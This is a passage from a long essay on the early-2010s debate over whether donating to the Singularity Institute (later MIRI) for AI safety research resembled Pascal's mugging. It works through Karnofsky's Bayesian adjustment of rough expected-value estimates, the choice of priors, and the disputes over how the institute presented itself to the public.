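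Karnofsky's own figures don't imply a Pascal-sized chance either. He put the probability that Friendliness theory was irrelevant at over 90%, and the probability of disaster if somebody relied on it at over 90% too. That leaves less than a 10% chance that the theory is relevant and less than a 10% chance that it works, or less than 1% for both. This is only an upper limit, and he thought the work more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, but nothing in his figures requires a donor to consider chances of one in a trillion. He objected to weak arguments and possible harm, and the supporters who told him that a tiny chance was enough conceded more than he had asked.

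A higher estimate of the danger from AI doesn't always mean a higher chance that one dollar decides the outcome. If AI is very dangerous because the problem is nearly impossible to solve, another dollar achieves little. Experts' estimates of the danger, including those from 2025 and 2026, therefore apply only to the first column. The chance that one dollar decides the outcome could even have fallen as the estimated danger rose, if enough money has entered the field that the next dollar adds less.

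### A vote or a mugging

In Beckstead's voting example, one voter has only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election because so many people share the decision, though together they are certain to decide it. The donor's one in a billion chance is small for a similar reason, since a 1% chance is divided among 10 million dollars.

Suppose a mugger's story has a one in a billion chance of being true and that, if it is true, a single dollar is enough to save everyone. The first dollar he receives is as likely to be decisive as the donor's. But if 10 million people each pay him a dollar, the chance that they achieve anything is still one in a billion, because every payment depends on whether he really has magic powers.

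Someone who maximises expected value won't care about this difference when deciding about the first dollar. It matters to people who want to ignore very small chances but judge a project as a whole rather than each contribution to it. They can refuse the mugger and still fund the research. This is probably the institute's best answer to the comparison with Pascal, provided the 1% is believable.

However, the research resembles the mugger's story in one way. All the donations depend on the same few assumptions, for example that advanced AI will pursue goals in the way the institute feared, and that mathematics done decades earlier will apply to it. If those assumptions are false, none of the donations will help. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-a-million chance of being true can't raise the chance of success above that by giving more. So a donor has to estimate the chance that the whole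 effort would succeed with all the money it could use, and then decide whether that chance is large enough to act on.

The institute's supporters also had much weaker evidence about their odds than voters have. People can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results. Lottery odds are even easier to work out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post imagined a lottery in which a $1 ticket had a 1 in 250 million chance of winning $300 million, which makes it worth $1.20 on average. Another reader said he would buy the ticket at that price, but not if it cost enough to hurt. Both could rely on the odds because they were given in the example, whereas the institute's supporters had no record of earlier attempts to make advanced AI safe that they could use to estimate theirs. The tiny probability attached to a donation arose in the same way as a vote's, but people knew little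 more about its size than they would about the probability in the mugger's case.

### How much everyone together could do

In the discussion of the 2011 summer appeal, one commenter thought the second probability was very low. The commenter guessed that even with unlimited funding, research could reduce total existential risk by only about 1%, and thought no combination of programmes would reduce it by more than 3%, their threshold for a large reduction.

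The commenter admitted being confused about how to reason from there. One person's contribution makes only a small difference in either case, but the situation felt different to the commenter if society as a whole could achieve a lot. The commenter seems to have intuitively distinguished voting from Pascal's mugging. The commenter added that the 1% could itself be a gross overestimate, because people are so bad at judging small probabilities, and that an estimate of 5% would be less likely to be that far off.

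Someone replied that the commenter probably wasn't "97% confident that we have so little control over the future". The number makes sense if people either can prevent the catastrophe or can't. In that case, anyone who expects them to remove less than 3% of the risk must be more than 97% sure that they can't prevent it, which is very confident for a subject that hardly anyone had studied.

The reply is weaker if the commenter meant percentage points. If the total risk is 10%, removing three points means removing 30% of it, and a person needs to be only 70% sure that nothing can be done. Many reasonable people might have been that pessimistic in 2011. The second participant had thought about it a lot and was much more optimistic, but gave no further argument. The participant added that even a pessimist had good reason to think seriously about how to handle such uncertainty, and that none of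 this was an argument for supporting the institute in particular.

Even the pessimist's 1% is an ordinary probability, and sensible people insure their homes against smaller risks. But the estimate doesn't include a price. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save 70 million current lives in expectation. Saving that many people with mosquito nets would cost about $110 billion, based on GiveWell's estimate at about that time of $1,600 per life. A donor who counts only current lives should therefore choose the research if it would achieve the reduction for less than $110 billion, and the nets if it would cost more. "Unlimited funding" could mean an amount above or below that.

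### Kruel's discomfort

Alexander Kruel, a frequent critic of the institute on LessWrong, put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at 20% or more. He also agreed that Friendly AI research was a better use of charitable money than environmental work. But he could not accept dismissing the extinction of most species because of the expected value of colonising a distant supercluster. He was sceptical of calculating an action's value from everything that might logically follow from it.

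Yudkowsky had conceded that his species figures were made up and asked whether it mattered. He thought that in 200 million years, humanity's descendants across the galaxies would be unlikely to regret that humanity had settled those galaxies instead of saving more species. He held that people who reject a conclusion should be able to say which premise or step they disagree with.

Kruel replied that he couldn't, and that he could "only voice my discomfort". But he pointed out that Yudkowsky also rejected the conclusion of Pascal's mugging without being able to find the faulty step. Yudkowsky had no easy answer, since he had admitted in 2007 that he had no solution. Another member added that one can know a perpetual motion machine won't work long before finding the flaw in its design. A third thought that failing to find the flaw should at least bother you, because it shows that you don't fully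 understand the subject. That is a fair point about both Kruel and Yudkowsky. But we have very well-tested physical reasons to reject perpetual motion, and Kruel had nothing comparable to weigh against the value of the future.

He also argued that a person can find every premise of an argument likely but its conclusion unlikely. Ten independent premises, each 90% probable, have only about a 35% chance of all being true. This is a good reason to be less confident in long arguments, but it doesn't make an ordinary probability Pascalian. The chance would fall below one in a million only with more than 130 such premises.

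Kruel advised Yudkowsky that to persuade people like Karnofsky and Baez, the institute had to show that AI was more dangerous than they believed and that a contribution could make a difference. If it argued only from the implications, he wrote, they would still see its argument as Pascal's mugging.

### Matthews and Alexander

The same dispute came back in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement in Vox. Using Bostrom's total of 10^52 lives, he calculated that giving $1,000 to the institute, by then called MIRI, would save 10^35 lives in expectation if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, but practically nobody if it cut that chance by something like 10^-66. Matthews had no faith that anyone understood the risks well enough to tell which figure was right, and he thought the argument for donating depended on knowing.

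The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, agreeing that such arguments were shaky but writing that the AI risk movement didn't depend on them or use them very often. This doesn't necessarily contradict Karnofsky, who was reporting what supporters told him, while the institute's public appeals had contained no such arguments.

Alexander's main objection was that nobody should ever use a probability like 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a hostile AI. In that second, a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The 2016 election has just ended in an exact tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander estimated the chance of all this at 10^-65. Anyone who says 10^-66 is claiming that a $1,000 donation is ten times less likely to help than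 all this is to happen.

The reply is funny and effective against the number Matthews chose, but a sceptic doesn't need a number nearly that small. Suppose $1,000 spent on aid would save one life for certain. The table shows how much that $1,000 would have to reduce the risk of extinction to do as well.

| Lives at stake | Cut in risk needed from $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10^52 (Bostrom's largest total) | 10^-52 |
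| 10^16 (Bostrom's Earth-only total) | 10^-16 |
| 7 billion (people now alive) | 1.4 × 10^-10 |

It would be strange to insist that a donation does less than the first of these, but a donor can reasonably doubt that $1,000 cuts the risk by one part in seven billion. A donor who counts only people now alive can therefore still side with Matthews. Alexander wrote that you have to stretch your own credulity to find numbers for which Bostrom's argument fails. That is true when 10^52 lives are at stake, but only because so many lives make almost any probability sufficient, so he was defending the reasoning he had just said the movement didn't depend on.

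His story also sets a minimum only for the chance that a donation helps. The donor needs to know that chance minus the chance that the donation does harm, and the difference can be arbitrarily close to zero, or negative.

Alexander added that scientists can predict the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike fairly precisely, that it is far higher than 10^-66, and that the argument applies to asteroids just as well. But the asteroid figure is the chance of a disaster, whereas Matthews had been guessing at the effect of a donation. Alexander didn't fully follow the arithmetic in his own giving. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk charities, a choice he said he couldn't justify and called "a sanity-preserving exception".

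## Correcting rough estimates

Even a donor who thought the institute's chances were ordinary had to decide how far to trust an estimate built from guesses. In two 2011 posts on this problem, Karnofsky argued that a donor should move a rough estimate towards what they would have expected before seeing it, and move it further the rougher it is. This is called Bayesian adjustment, after Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

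He published the first post, GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, in August 2011 and copied it to LessWrong. One of his examples, unrelated to extinction, was a recommendation of the charity Deworm the World by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities. Crouch started from a published estimate that deworming buys a year of healthy life for $3.40. He reasoned that even if the 26% of the charity's money that went on other things was wasted, the cost would rise only to $4.60. Crouch had allowed for waste at the charity but had taken the $3.40 literally. By November, GiveWell had found major problems in the source of that figure.

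Karnofsky thought this way of deciding gave people no reason to prefer good evidence. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you take both numbers at face value, you should let the child drown and fund the research. Charities would also do best by announcing a high-value programme and disclosing nothing that might lower the estimate.

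### Restaurants and beers

His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled the problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Applied to the restaurants, that rule gives the new one

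$$\frac{3 \times 5 + 10 \times 3.66}{13} \approx 3.97$$

and the old one about 4.70. The more real reviews there are, the less the ten imaginary ones matter.

The choice of ten is a judgement. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger number, and that when the site lowered it, little-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list. For a charity, even which average to use is unclear, because a deworming programme could be compared with other deworming programmes, with health charities or with all charities.

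Few people in the debate rejected the principle. Toby Ord, who helped to run Giving What We Can, commented on GiveWell's blog that a person who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. He wrote that his group already made such corrections informally. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects Karnofsky's post with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint because lucky errors helped make it look best. If 100 charities are equally good and the estimates contain only random errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. (The standard deviation measures spread. About two thirds of a normal, bell-shaped distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean.) Muehlhauser wrote a post about the curse in September 2011 and also recommended Bayesian adjustment.

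### The formula

Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another way to weight the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose your prior, what you believe about the charity's effect before you see the estimate, is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation s. The corrected value is the average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

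$$\text{corrected value} = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + x/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}$$

Karnofsky set the prior's mean at 0, which represents an average charity, and its standard deviation at 1. Correction lowers an estimate of 10 to 8 if its error is 0.5, to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10.

He then considered estimates so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the stated one, so that an estimate of X has an error of X as well. The formula gives

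$$\frac{X/X^2}{1 + 1/X^2} = \frac{X}{1 + X^2}$$

After correction, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Above 1, larger estimates deserve less weight because their error grows with them, until they contain almost no information.

Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. A donor might think it cautious to assume that the mugger's claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and count only the remaining 0.01%. If the claimed value is a million, that discount still leaves 100, while the formula leaves about 0.000001. He made the same criticism of people who multiply a suspiciously high estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the size of the cut has no particular relation to how rough the estimate is.

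He did not want donors to run the formula on real charities. He doubted that anyone could write down a good prior, and trusted his intuition to draw on more information than he could list. He admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. He also said he was more confident in his informal objections than in the mathematics.

### Several independent estimates

The second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, is about what to do when all the estimates are rough. Suppose K people estimate a charity's value independently, each arrives at X, and each has an error of X. Together they have an error of X/√K, and the corrected value is

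$$\frac{KX}{X^2 + K}$$

For a claimed value of 10, the corrected value is 0.1 with one such estimate, 0.4 with four, 2 with 25 and 5 with 100. With a single estimate, the corrected value cannot exceed 0.5, whatever the claimed value.

Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more by checking a charity's story from different angles than by looking for the highest estimate. He compared GiveWell's method to investigative journalism. The checks have to be independent, though, and he thought separate calculations about the same charity usually share data and assumptions. For example, Salamon's estimate and the safety-culture model both put the value of AI safety work at several lives per dollar or more, but they came from the same small circle and relied on the assumption that early work could be decisive.

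### Does the error grow with the claim?

The surprising result that a larger estimate can have a lower corrected value depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate. Ord accepted that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it should grow so fast. He suggested an error equal to half the estimate, or to its square root. The table shows the corrected value for each.

| Estimate | Error equal to estimate | Error half the estimate | Error the square root |
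|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.999 |

Halving the error only moves the peak. If the error grows with the square root of the estimate X, the corrected value is X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. If the error grows even more slowly, the corrected value rises without limit.

Karnofsky replied that in back-of-the-envelope calculations, the chance that the right answer is zero stays about the same however large the estimate is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. A LessWrong reader objected, in a comment on GiveWell's second post, that the prior already includes suspicion of high estimates, so Karnofsky was counting that suspicion twice. Another commenter, Ron Noble, pointed out that because the errors are symmetrical, the model implies that the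 better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be one of the worst in the world.

Karnofsky found the result intuitive. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake in his calculation. Such suspicion is reasonable when a familiar kind of calculation gives an absurd answer, but it is less clear that it applies to a claim about preventing extinction, where anyone would expect a large result if the work succeeds at all.

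Yudkowsky objected to one of Karnofsky's charts, in which the prior had a mean of 0, the estimate was 10 and both had a standard deviation of 1. The two curves barely overlap, and the combined estimate of 5 is extremely unlikely under both. He wrote that somebody in that position should conclude that either the prior or the estimate is wrong, instead of multiplying them. Another reader thought, probably correctly, that the chart was only meant to show how the formula works. But the objection matters for any prior that makes a claim nearly impossible.

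### Charities that differ by factors

Carl Shulman made that objection in the discussion of GiveWell's second post. Vaccination in poor countries appeared to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normally distributed prior, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. Someone who held that prior could never believe that smallpox vaccination had done much more good than ordinary charity, even in hindsight, because a hoax would always be more likely.

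Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unrealistic as a distribution of lives saved. He had used it to keep the illustration simple, and thought a log-normal prior quite defensible. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm is normally distributed, so charities differ by factors rather than fixed amounts. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), about 1 in 1,900 charities would be at least 100 times better than one at the 90th percentile, which is rare but believable.

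Shulman elsewhere guessed that vaccination might do a billionth as much as focused work on existential risk. So suppose somebody estimates that a charity is 10^9 times as good as the median one. The prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the estimate has an error of three, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that it is right to within a factor of 1,000. In orders of magnitude, the formula gives

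$$\frac{0/1^2 + 9/3^2}{1/1^2 + 1/3^2} = 0.9$$

and 10^0.9 is about 8. The median of the corrected distribution has fallen from a billion to 8.

Expected value depends on the mean, however, and the long upper tail of a log-normal distribution pulls the mean above the median. The mean was therefore already about 14 times the median charity before the estimate, and it is about 86 times the median after the correction. A claim of a billion multiplies the expected value by only about six. If the error were nine orders of magnitude, as large as the claim, the mean would rise only from 14 to 18.

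Guy Srinivasan, the donor who had tried to correct the safety-culture model, pointed out that log-normal priors would change Karnofsky's graphs, because averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the median, which is lower than the mean. The gap between the two depends heavily on how widely charities differ. The table keeps the same claim of 10^9 and the same error and changes only the prior's standard deviation.

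| Spread of charities, in orders of magnitude | Median after correction | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 390 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 590 | 40,000 | 910,000 |

Widening the spread from one order of magnitude to two raises the mean about 10,000-fold. Two people who assume different spreads can therefore agree on the formula, the claim and its error but still disagree about where to give.

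David Barry had tried to put numbers on such a prior in a comment on GiveWell's first post. He took a published estimate of $100 per life for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. He assumed that GiveWell would place this figure in the top 5%, and that the charities' effectiveness had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The median charity would then save a life for about $4,500, which he thought explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend one based on the $100 estimate.

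But $4,500 is the median cost. With a spread this wide, a donor who gave at random among these charities would save a life for about $315 on average, because a few of them would save lives extraordinarily cheaply. That is less than the $1,600 GiveWell estimated for the Against Malaria Foundation, so Barry's spread was probably too wide to describe GiveWell's views.

Applying Barry's prior to Salamon's eight lives per dollar, again with an error of three orders of magnitude, gives a median of about $1,600 per life and a mean of about $140. The institute is then roughly as cost-effective as mosquito nets by the median and about 11 times better by the mean. Barry built the prior for a different kind of charity, so this is only an illustration.

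Karnofsky's later version, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), uses the median. In a note, he explained that very fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, have unrealistically high means. He wrote that his points also held for means, but he hadn't worked out a distribution with a sensible mean. This is a large gap for somebody maximising expected value, because the mean is the quantity in dispute.

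### Smallpox and fat tails

The argument resumed in December 2011 under the appeal Louie had posted for the institute. Louie wrote that GiveWell's process would have led it to argue against eradicating smallpox a century earlier, and credited the point to Shulman. Shulman corrected him, saying his point had been that the example priors would more or less have ruled out the great successes of the past. He had expected Karnofsky to see this as a problem, and had not said that GiveWell would have opposed eradicating smallpox.

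Louie also complained that correcting a result until it feels right puts a "pretty big finger on the scale", and asked why anyone should bother doing the analysis first. Karnofsky answered that his argument was much closer to requiring extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims than to disregarding them. He had already told the institute what kind of evidence would change his mind.

Shulman himself raised the objection about fat tails. The simplicity rule that Yudkowsky had considered for Pascal's mugging gives a prior with fat tails, and the sum that makes the mugging a problem already includes all the Bayesian updating. Karnofsky's formula avoids the problem only because a normal or log-normal prior makes vast payoffs almost impossible. Shulman thought that choosing such a prior without justification assumed the problem away.

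Karnofsky conceded that his analysis might be irrelevant to people who hold such priors, but he still thought he had shown a connection between the shape of a prior and Pascal's mugging that many had missed. In his reply to Noble a few weeks later, he proposed testing whether the prior probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. He expected his broad conclusions to hold if it does, and strange implications like the mugging to follow if it doesn't, but said he had not proved this.

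Shulman also argued that if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some past work, such as tracking 90% of the largest asteroids for a few million dollars a year, must have had enormous expected value. But a log-normal prior with a spread of one order of magnitude gives a charity 10^20 times better than the median a chance of about 10^-89. Anyone who held to that prior would have to conclude that humanity is doomed, or at least that its future will be limited. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought it absurd that armchair reasoning from opinions about charity could prove such a thing.

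### The reply the institute paid for

In March 2013 the institute funded a long reply to both posts, which appeared on LessWrong. It opens with a small example that concedes Karnofsky's point. Suppose a new invention has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analyst studies it, finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. A report of 100 is four times as likely when the true value is 100 as when it is anything else. Such a report raises the chance of 100 from 0.01% to only 0.04%, and the expected value from 0.51 to 0.54.

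The example works because the high value started out so improbable. If its chance had been 1%, with the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, the same report would have raised the expected value from about 1.5 to 4.4. The reply mainly argues that Karnofsky's models need a prior like the example's, which makes high values very improbable. In his normal model, a value ten standard deviations from the average is about 10^22 times less probable than the average. A rough estimate whose error equals its size favours the claimed value over zero by only about 1.65 to 1, so it can never offset that improbability.

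The writer then asked how sceptical a donor would have to be to justify preferring aid that saves a life for $1,000. A donor who counts only people alive today would have to put the chance that an estimate like Salamon's is right below about 1 in 10,000.

The writer returned to asteroids as a less speculative case. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes about once in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million risk per century. Surveys costing about $100 million had ruled out such an impact in the near future. On this rough arithmetic, $10,000 spent on surveys saved one current life plus a ten-billionth of humanity's future. To match aid that saves a life for $1,000, that future needs to be worth only about ten times as much as everyone alive today. Because astronomers can measure how often asteroids strike, this is good evidence against a prior that excludes all such work, though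 it doesn't show that AI research is equally cost-effective.

A sceptical prior also doesn't have to be as severe as a log-normal one. Under the log-normal prior with a spread of one order of magnitude, a charity a billion times better than the median has a probability of about 10^-19. The reply gives the example of a power law, in which a charity 100 times better is 1,000 times rarer. This prior passes Karnofsky's test, but the evidence for the better charity has to be only ten times stronger to make up for its rarity, and a careful investigation could plausibly provide that.

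To show how extreme such numbers are, the writer imagined a magical coin that always lands heads if a vast future is at stake and somebody can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone who started with a probability of 10^-19 should still think the claim unlikely after 60.

The writer also warned against correcting an estimate twice. If the person who made it has already reduced it because it looked too good, a donor who reduces it again counts the same doubt twice. Salamon's figure doesn't seem to include much correction of this kind.

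### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had never thought Bayesian adjustment ruled out existential risk charities. He said it ruled out charities that made no strong case for their own impact and relied on the idea that any chance is enough. He thought donors should support a charity that made a strong case overall, and that he and the writer agreed on this, though perhaps not on how strong the case had to be or whether the institute had made one.

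This is partly consistent with what he wrote in 2011. He told Beckstead then that his prior was narrow enough to have a real effect on claims like a "1% chance of saving the world", but he did not say that it reduced them to nothing. Beckstead, who had been very sceptical that the analysis could rank work on existential risk below aid, now defended him, noting that GiveWell was treating global catastrophic risks as a priority for its newer research.

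Karnofsky's most important clarification, which answers the Charity Doomsday Argument well, was that his prior described how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. If the future is vast, saving a child from malaria may also affect it through a long chain of consequences. All charities then become more valuable together, so a donor can believe in a huge future without believing that one charity is 10^20 times better than the rest.

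It leaves open how large the differences are. The 2013 reply roughly estimates one such consequence. If a country of 100 million people brings space settlement forward by a month, each person accounts for about 25 milliseconds of that. The reply values this gain, for which perhaps $1,000 of aid would be enough, at about the same as a cut in extinction risk of one in billions of billions. By Salamon's figures, $1,000 given to the institute cuts the risk by about one in a million, which is more than a trillion times as much. Aid may also make humanity safer or less safe in ways this comparison leaves out, and nobody had numbers for those effects.

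He also denied that assigning a very low probability must be overconfident. If somebody picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100, each number has a 10^-100 chance of being picked, yet you believe them when they tell you which one it was. This is true, and it fits with the example of the coin. A low prior is harmless when good evidence could overturn it. But a back-of-the-envelope calculation is weak evidence, and donors had little other evidence about the institute.

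In 2014 Karnofsky restated the model to answer readers who thought he wanted to lower every uncertain probability. He wrote that a person has several ways of judging an action and should give less weight to the ones they trust less. Suppose one calculation gives a donation a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^50 lives, but the person has no idea whether the true expected number is near zero or near 10^49. That calculation should barely move them from what they expect of donations in general. Karnofsky wanted to be someone who would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would refuse the same offer from a stranger in the street. The model explains that difference, though it uses medians rather than expected values to do so.

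### What could settle the prior

Researchers can measure part of the prior for health charities by estimating the cost-effectiveness of many programmes and seeing how widely the results vary. One LessWrong reader thought the published data strongly supported a log-normal distribution. Ord considered that a useful approximation that fails at both ends, because some programmes do harm and others save at least as much money as they cost.

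The variation in the estimates includes their errors, so it exaggerates how much the charities really differ. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variances add up:

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{error variance}$$

Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and a typical error of 1.7 orders. The true spread is then about one order of magnitude, and using one instead of two changes the corrected mean for the claim of 10^9 by a factor of 10,000. Researchers can estimate the error by repeating studies or checking programmes afterwards, as GiveWell did with VillageReach.

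None of this applies easily to the institute. Beckstead thought Karnofsky's prior was reasonable for health charities in poor countries but implausible for charity in general. The 2013 reply gave the analogy of somebody who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. That person can reasonably expect the first swan they see in the south to be white, but not at odds of a million to one.

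A smooth curve may not suit a single research project. A commenter on GiveWell's second post imagined a charity that claims to have invented a safe HIV vaccine costing $20 a dose. The charity is nearly worthless if the claim is false and one of the best in the world if it is true. Anything in between is unlikely, so the distribution has two peaks, and an average of the claim and the prior would fall in the gap between them. A donor needs to know how likely the claim is to be true, and evidence about the team and its results bears on that much more directly than how widely malaria programmes vary.

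The most relevant data would be a list of past projects that looked enormously valuable on paper, and their outcomes. It would have to include failures as well as successes such as smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that Shulman also cited. Hanson's leverage penalty is a substitute that needs no data, but it has the problems Yudkowsky found. Karnofsky's impression was that many actions would have looked enormously valuable and few had worked out, though he gave no count.

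A short list of projects would provide little evidence about whether the estimated chances of success were right. If every project had a 10% chance of success, five would all fail 59% of the time. It would take nearly 30 failures in a row to reject the 10% estimate at the usual 5% significance level, and about 300 to reject an estimate of 1%.

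## Huge stakes as a means of persuasion

Few donors would work through an argument about prior distributions. Most people met the institute's case in a talk, a web page or a blog comment, where a huge number had to impress them quickly. Critics complained that such numbers put people off, misled those who believed them, and could be used to excuse bad behaviour. The first two complaints are in tension, because the more people the numbers put off, the fewer they could mislead.

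### Reactions to eight lives per dollar

Salamon's figure drew opposite reactions in the comments on the Singularity Institute's 2011 summer appeal. It made one reader suspect a mistake. Peter Wildeford was interested enough to promise to look at the supporting material, but he had not yet donated.

The New Atlantis reporter who heard the 2009 talk thought such estimates always have "a touch of the absurd" and found this one especially silly. Salamon's delivery may have contributed to this reaction. By the reporter's account, Salamon took a long time to reach the estimate and then rushed through it, and the talk was an underwhelming end to the conference.

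By 2012 the institute's opponents were mocking the figure. *All heil the Robot Jesus* (2012) compared the staff to evangelists, gave eight lives per dollar as their highest estimate, and named Rain, who had donated his whole bank balance, as somebody they had "somehow managed to talk into giving them money".

Karnofsky's reaction was milder but mattered more. Karnofsky (2014) recalled that, around 2009, the way LessWrong members compared the institute with the Against Malaria Foundation had made him think many of them were pretty unreasonable. He was reconstructing several conversations from memory and said his complaint didn't apply to all the institute's supporters. His bad first impression didn't prevent later support, as he went on to run the grantmaker that gave the institute millions of dollars.

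These few reactions, from people who cared enough to write them down, show that the number could attract people or put them off, but not which happened more often.

### The public relations dispute of 2010

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (August 2010), a mathematics graduate student who posted as multifoliaterose argued that the institute's claims were doing damage, and that they could do so even if they were true. People who heard an unbelievable claim from someone known for worrying about existential risk could come to dislike the whole subject, and others would then avoid it so as not to be associated with such claims. He had met many clever people in graduate school who he wished would take existential risk seriously, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible.

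Multifoliaterose's main example was a statement Yudkowsky had made about his own importance. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that he knew of nobody at present who could take over his own part of the project. This sounded to multifoliaterose like a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more than almost anybody else's. He thought listeners had no way to check such a claim and would probably put it down to vanity.

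However, anyone at the institute who accepted the arithmetic had to believe something similar. At Salamon's rate of 800 lives for half a day's work, one full-time employee would save 400,000 people a year. Another LessWrong member asked how Yudkowsky was supposed to answer a potential donor who wanted to know whether his work was more valuable than everyone else's. The user multifoliaterose replied that organisations normally give out some kinds of information only when asked.

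Multifoliaterose believed that donations to the institute were, on balance, increasing existential risk. Shulman thought the institute had done some harm to the cause's reputation but more good overall. Multifoliaterose argued that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money until the institute required its staff to be more careful. Small donors would have had little leverage, since Thiel alone supplied between a third and half of the institute's income.

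Vassar, as multifoliaterose understood him, thought that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be useful anyway. Yudkowsky took a gentler position in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, saying he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who thought "oh, cool" and did nothing. He was mainly concerned with the top 5% of people, but he still cared how far the ideas spread, because that determined how many people the 5% was drawn from. This was a sensible way to recruit a small research team, but multifoliaterose replied that somebody who dismissed Yudkowsky too quickly might still be very capable, and that being open to strange ideas was a different talent from being good at research.

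An even bolder strategy might work for fundraising. One newcomer to the forum pointed out that, as a source of donations, a person who thinks you are nuts is no worse than one who has never heard of you. A charity can therefore divide opinion and "come out better financially". If a thousand people hear an extreme claim, five become donors and 200 decide that the institute is mad, its accounts will show the gain from the five but no loss from the 200. But another member listed people whose good opinion mattered for other reasons, including government funders, technology companies, military decision-makers and students choosing a career. If the 200 included a few of those, the harm could easily exceed the gain. Open Philanthropy later came to believe that the institute's writing had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive, which is evidence that this kind of harm occurred.

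One sceptic thought the problem was more fundamental than publicity. They knew of no reliable way to predict new technologies and thought an organisation worried about AI should be in close touch with computer science departments. People who study epidemics have to satisfy reviewers and government funders, so their claims survive criticism before the public hears them. This is probably the most useful comment in the discussion, because it suggests a remedy other than softer language.

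Another reader became interested after reading Yudkowsky's essays on rationality in late 2006 or early 2007. The essays convinced the reader that Yudkowsky knew how to think before the reader encountered his strange claims. If that was typical, the same claim could attract people who already trusted the speaker and repel strangers. A claim might repel strangers even without a number in it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* includes the recollections of an early follower who took the institute seriously but was embarrassed to mention it, because the word "singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

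The institute was aware of this. A commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, another post in the series, thought no one there would deny that it had a public relations problem, and described a lot of internal discussion about how to avoid sounding like a doomsday group.

In October, multifoliaterose published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes he had made. He had started his campaign during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, and had made personal criticisms without first trying other ways to make his point. He also hadn't shown his drafts to a supporter of the institute. Long conversations with Shulman afterwards convinced him that he had misread some of the institute's policies and hadn't known about some of its better work.

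The eighth mistake illustrated multifoliaterose's own thesis. He had written that VillageReach and Stop TB were better choices than the institute even for donors who took astronomical waste seriously, which Shulman found baffling. Multifoliaterose's reasoning was that money for proven charities strengthens a culture of effective giving, which might reduce existential risk in the long run. He hadn't explained this, so readers found his conclusion surprising and decided he had an agenda. In 2014 he added a note to the first post saying that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought, and that they no longer applied to the institute.

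### What donations and experiments can show

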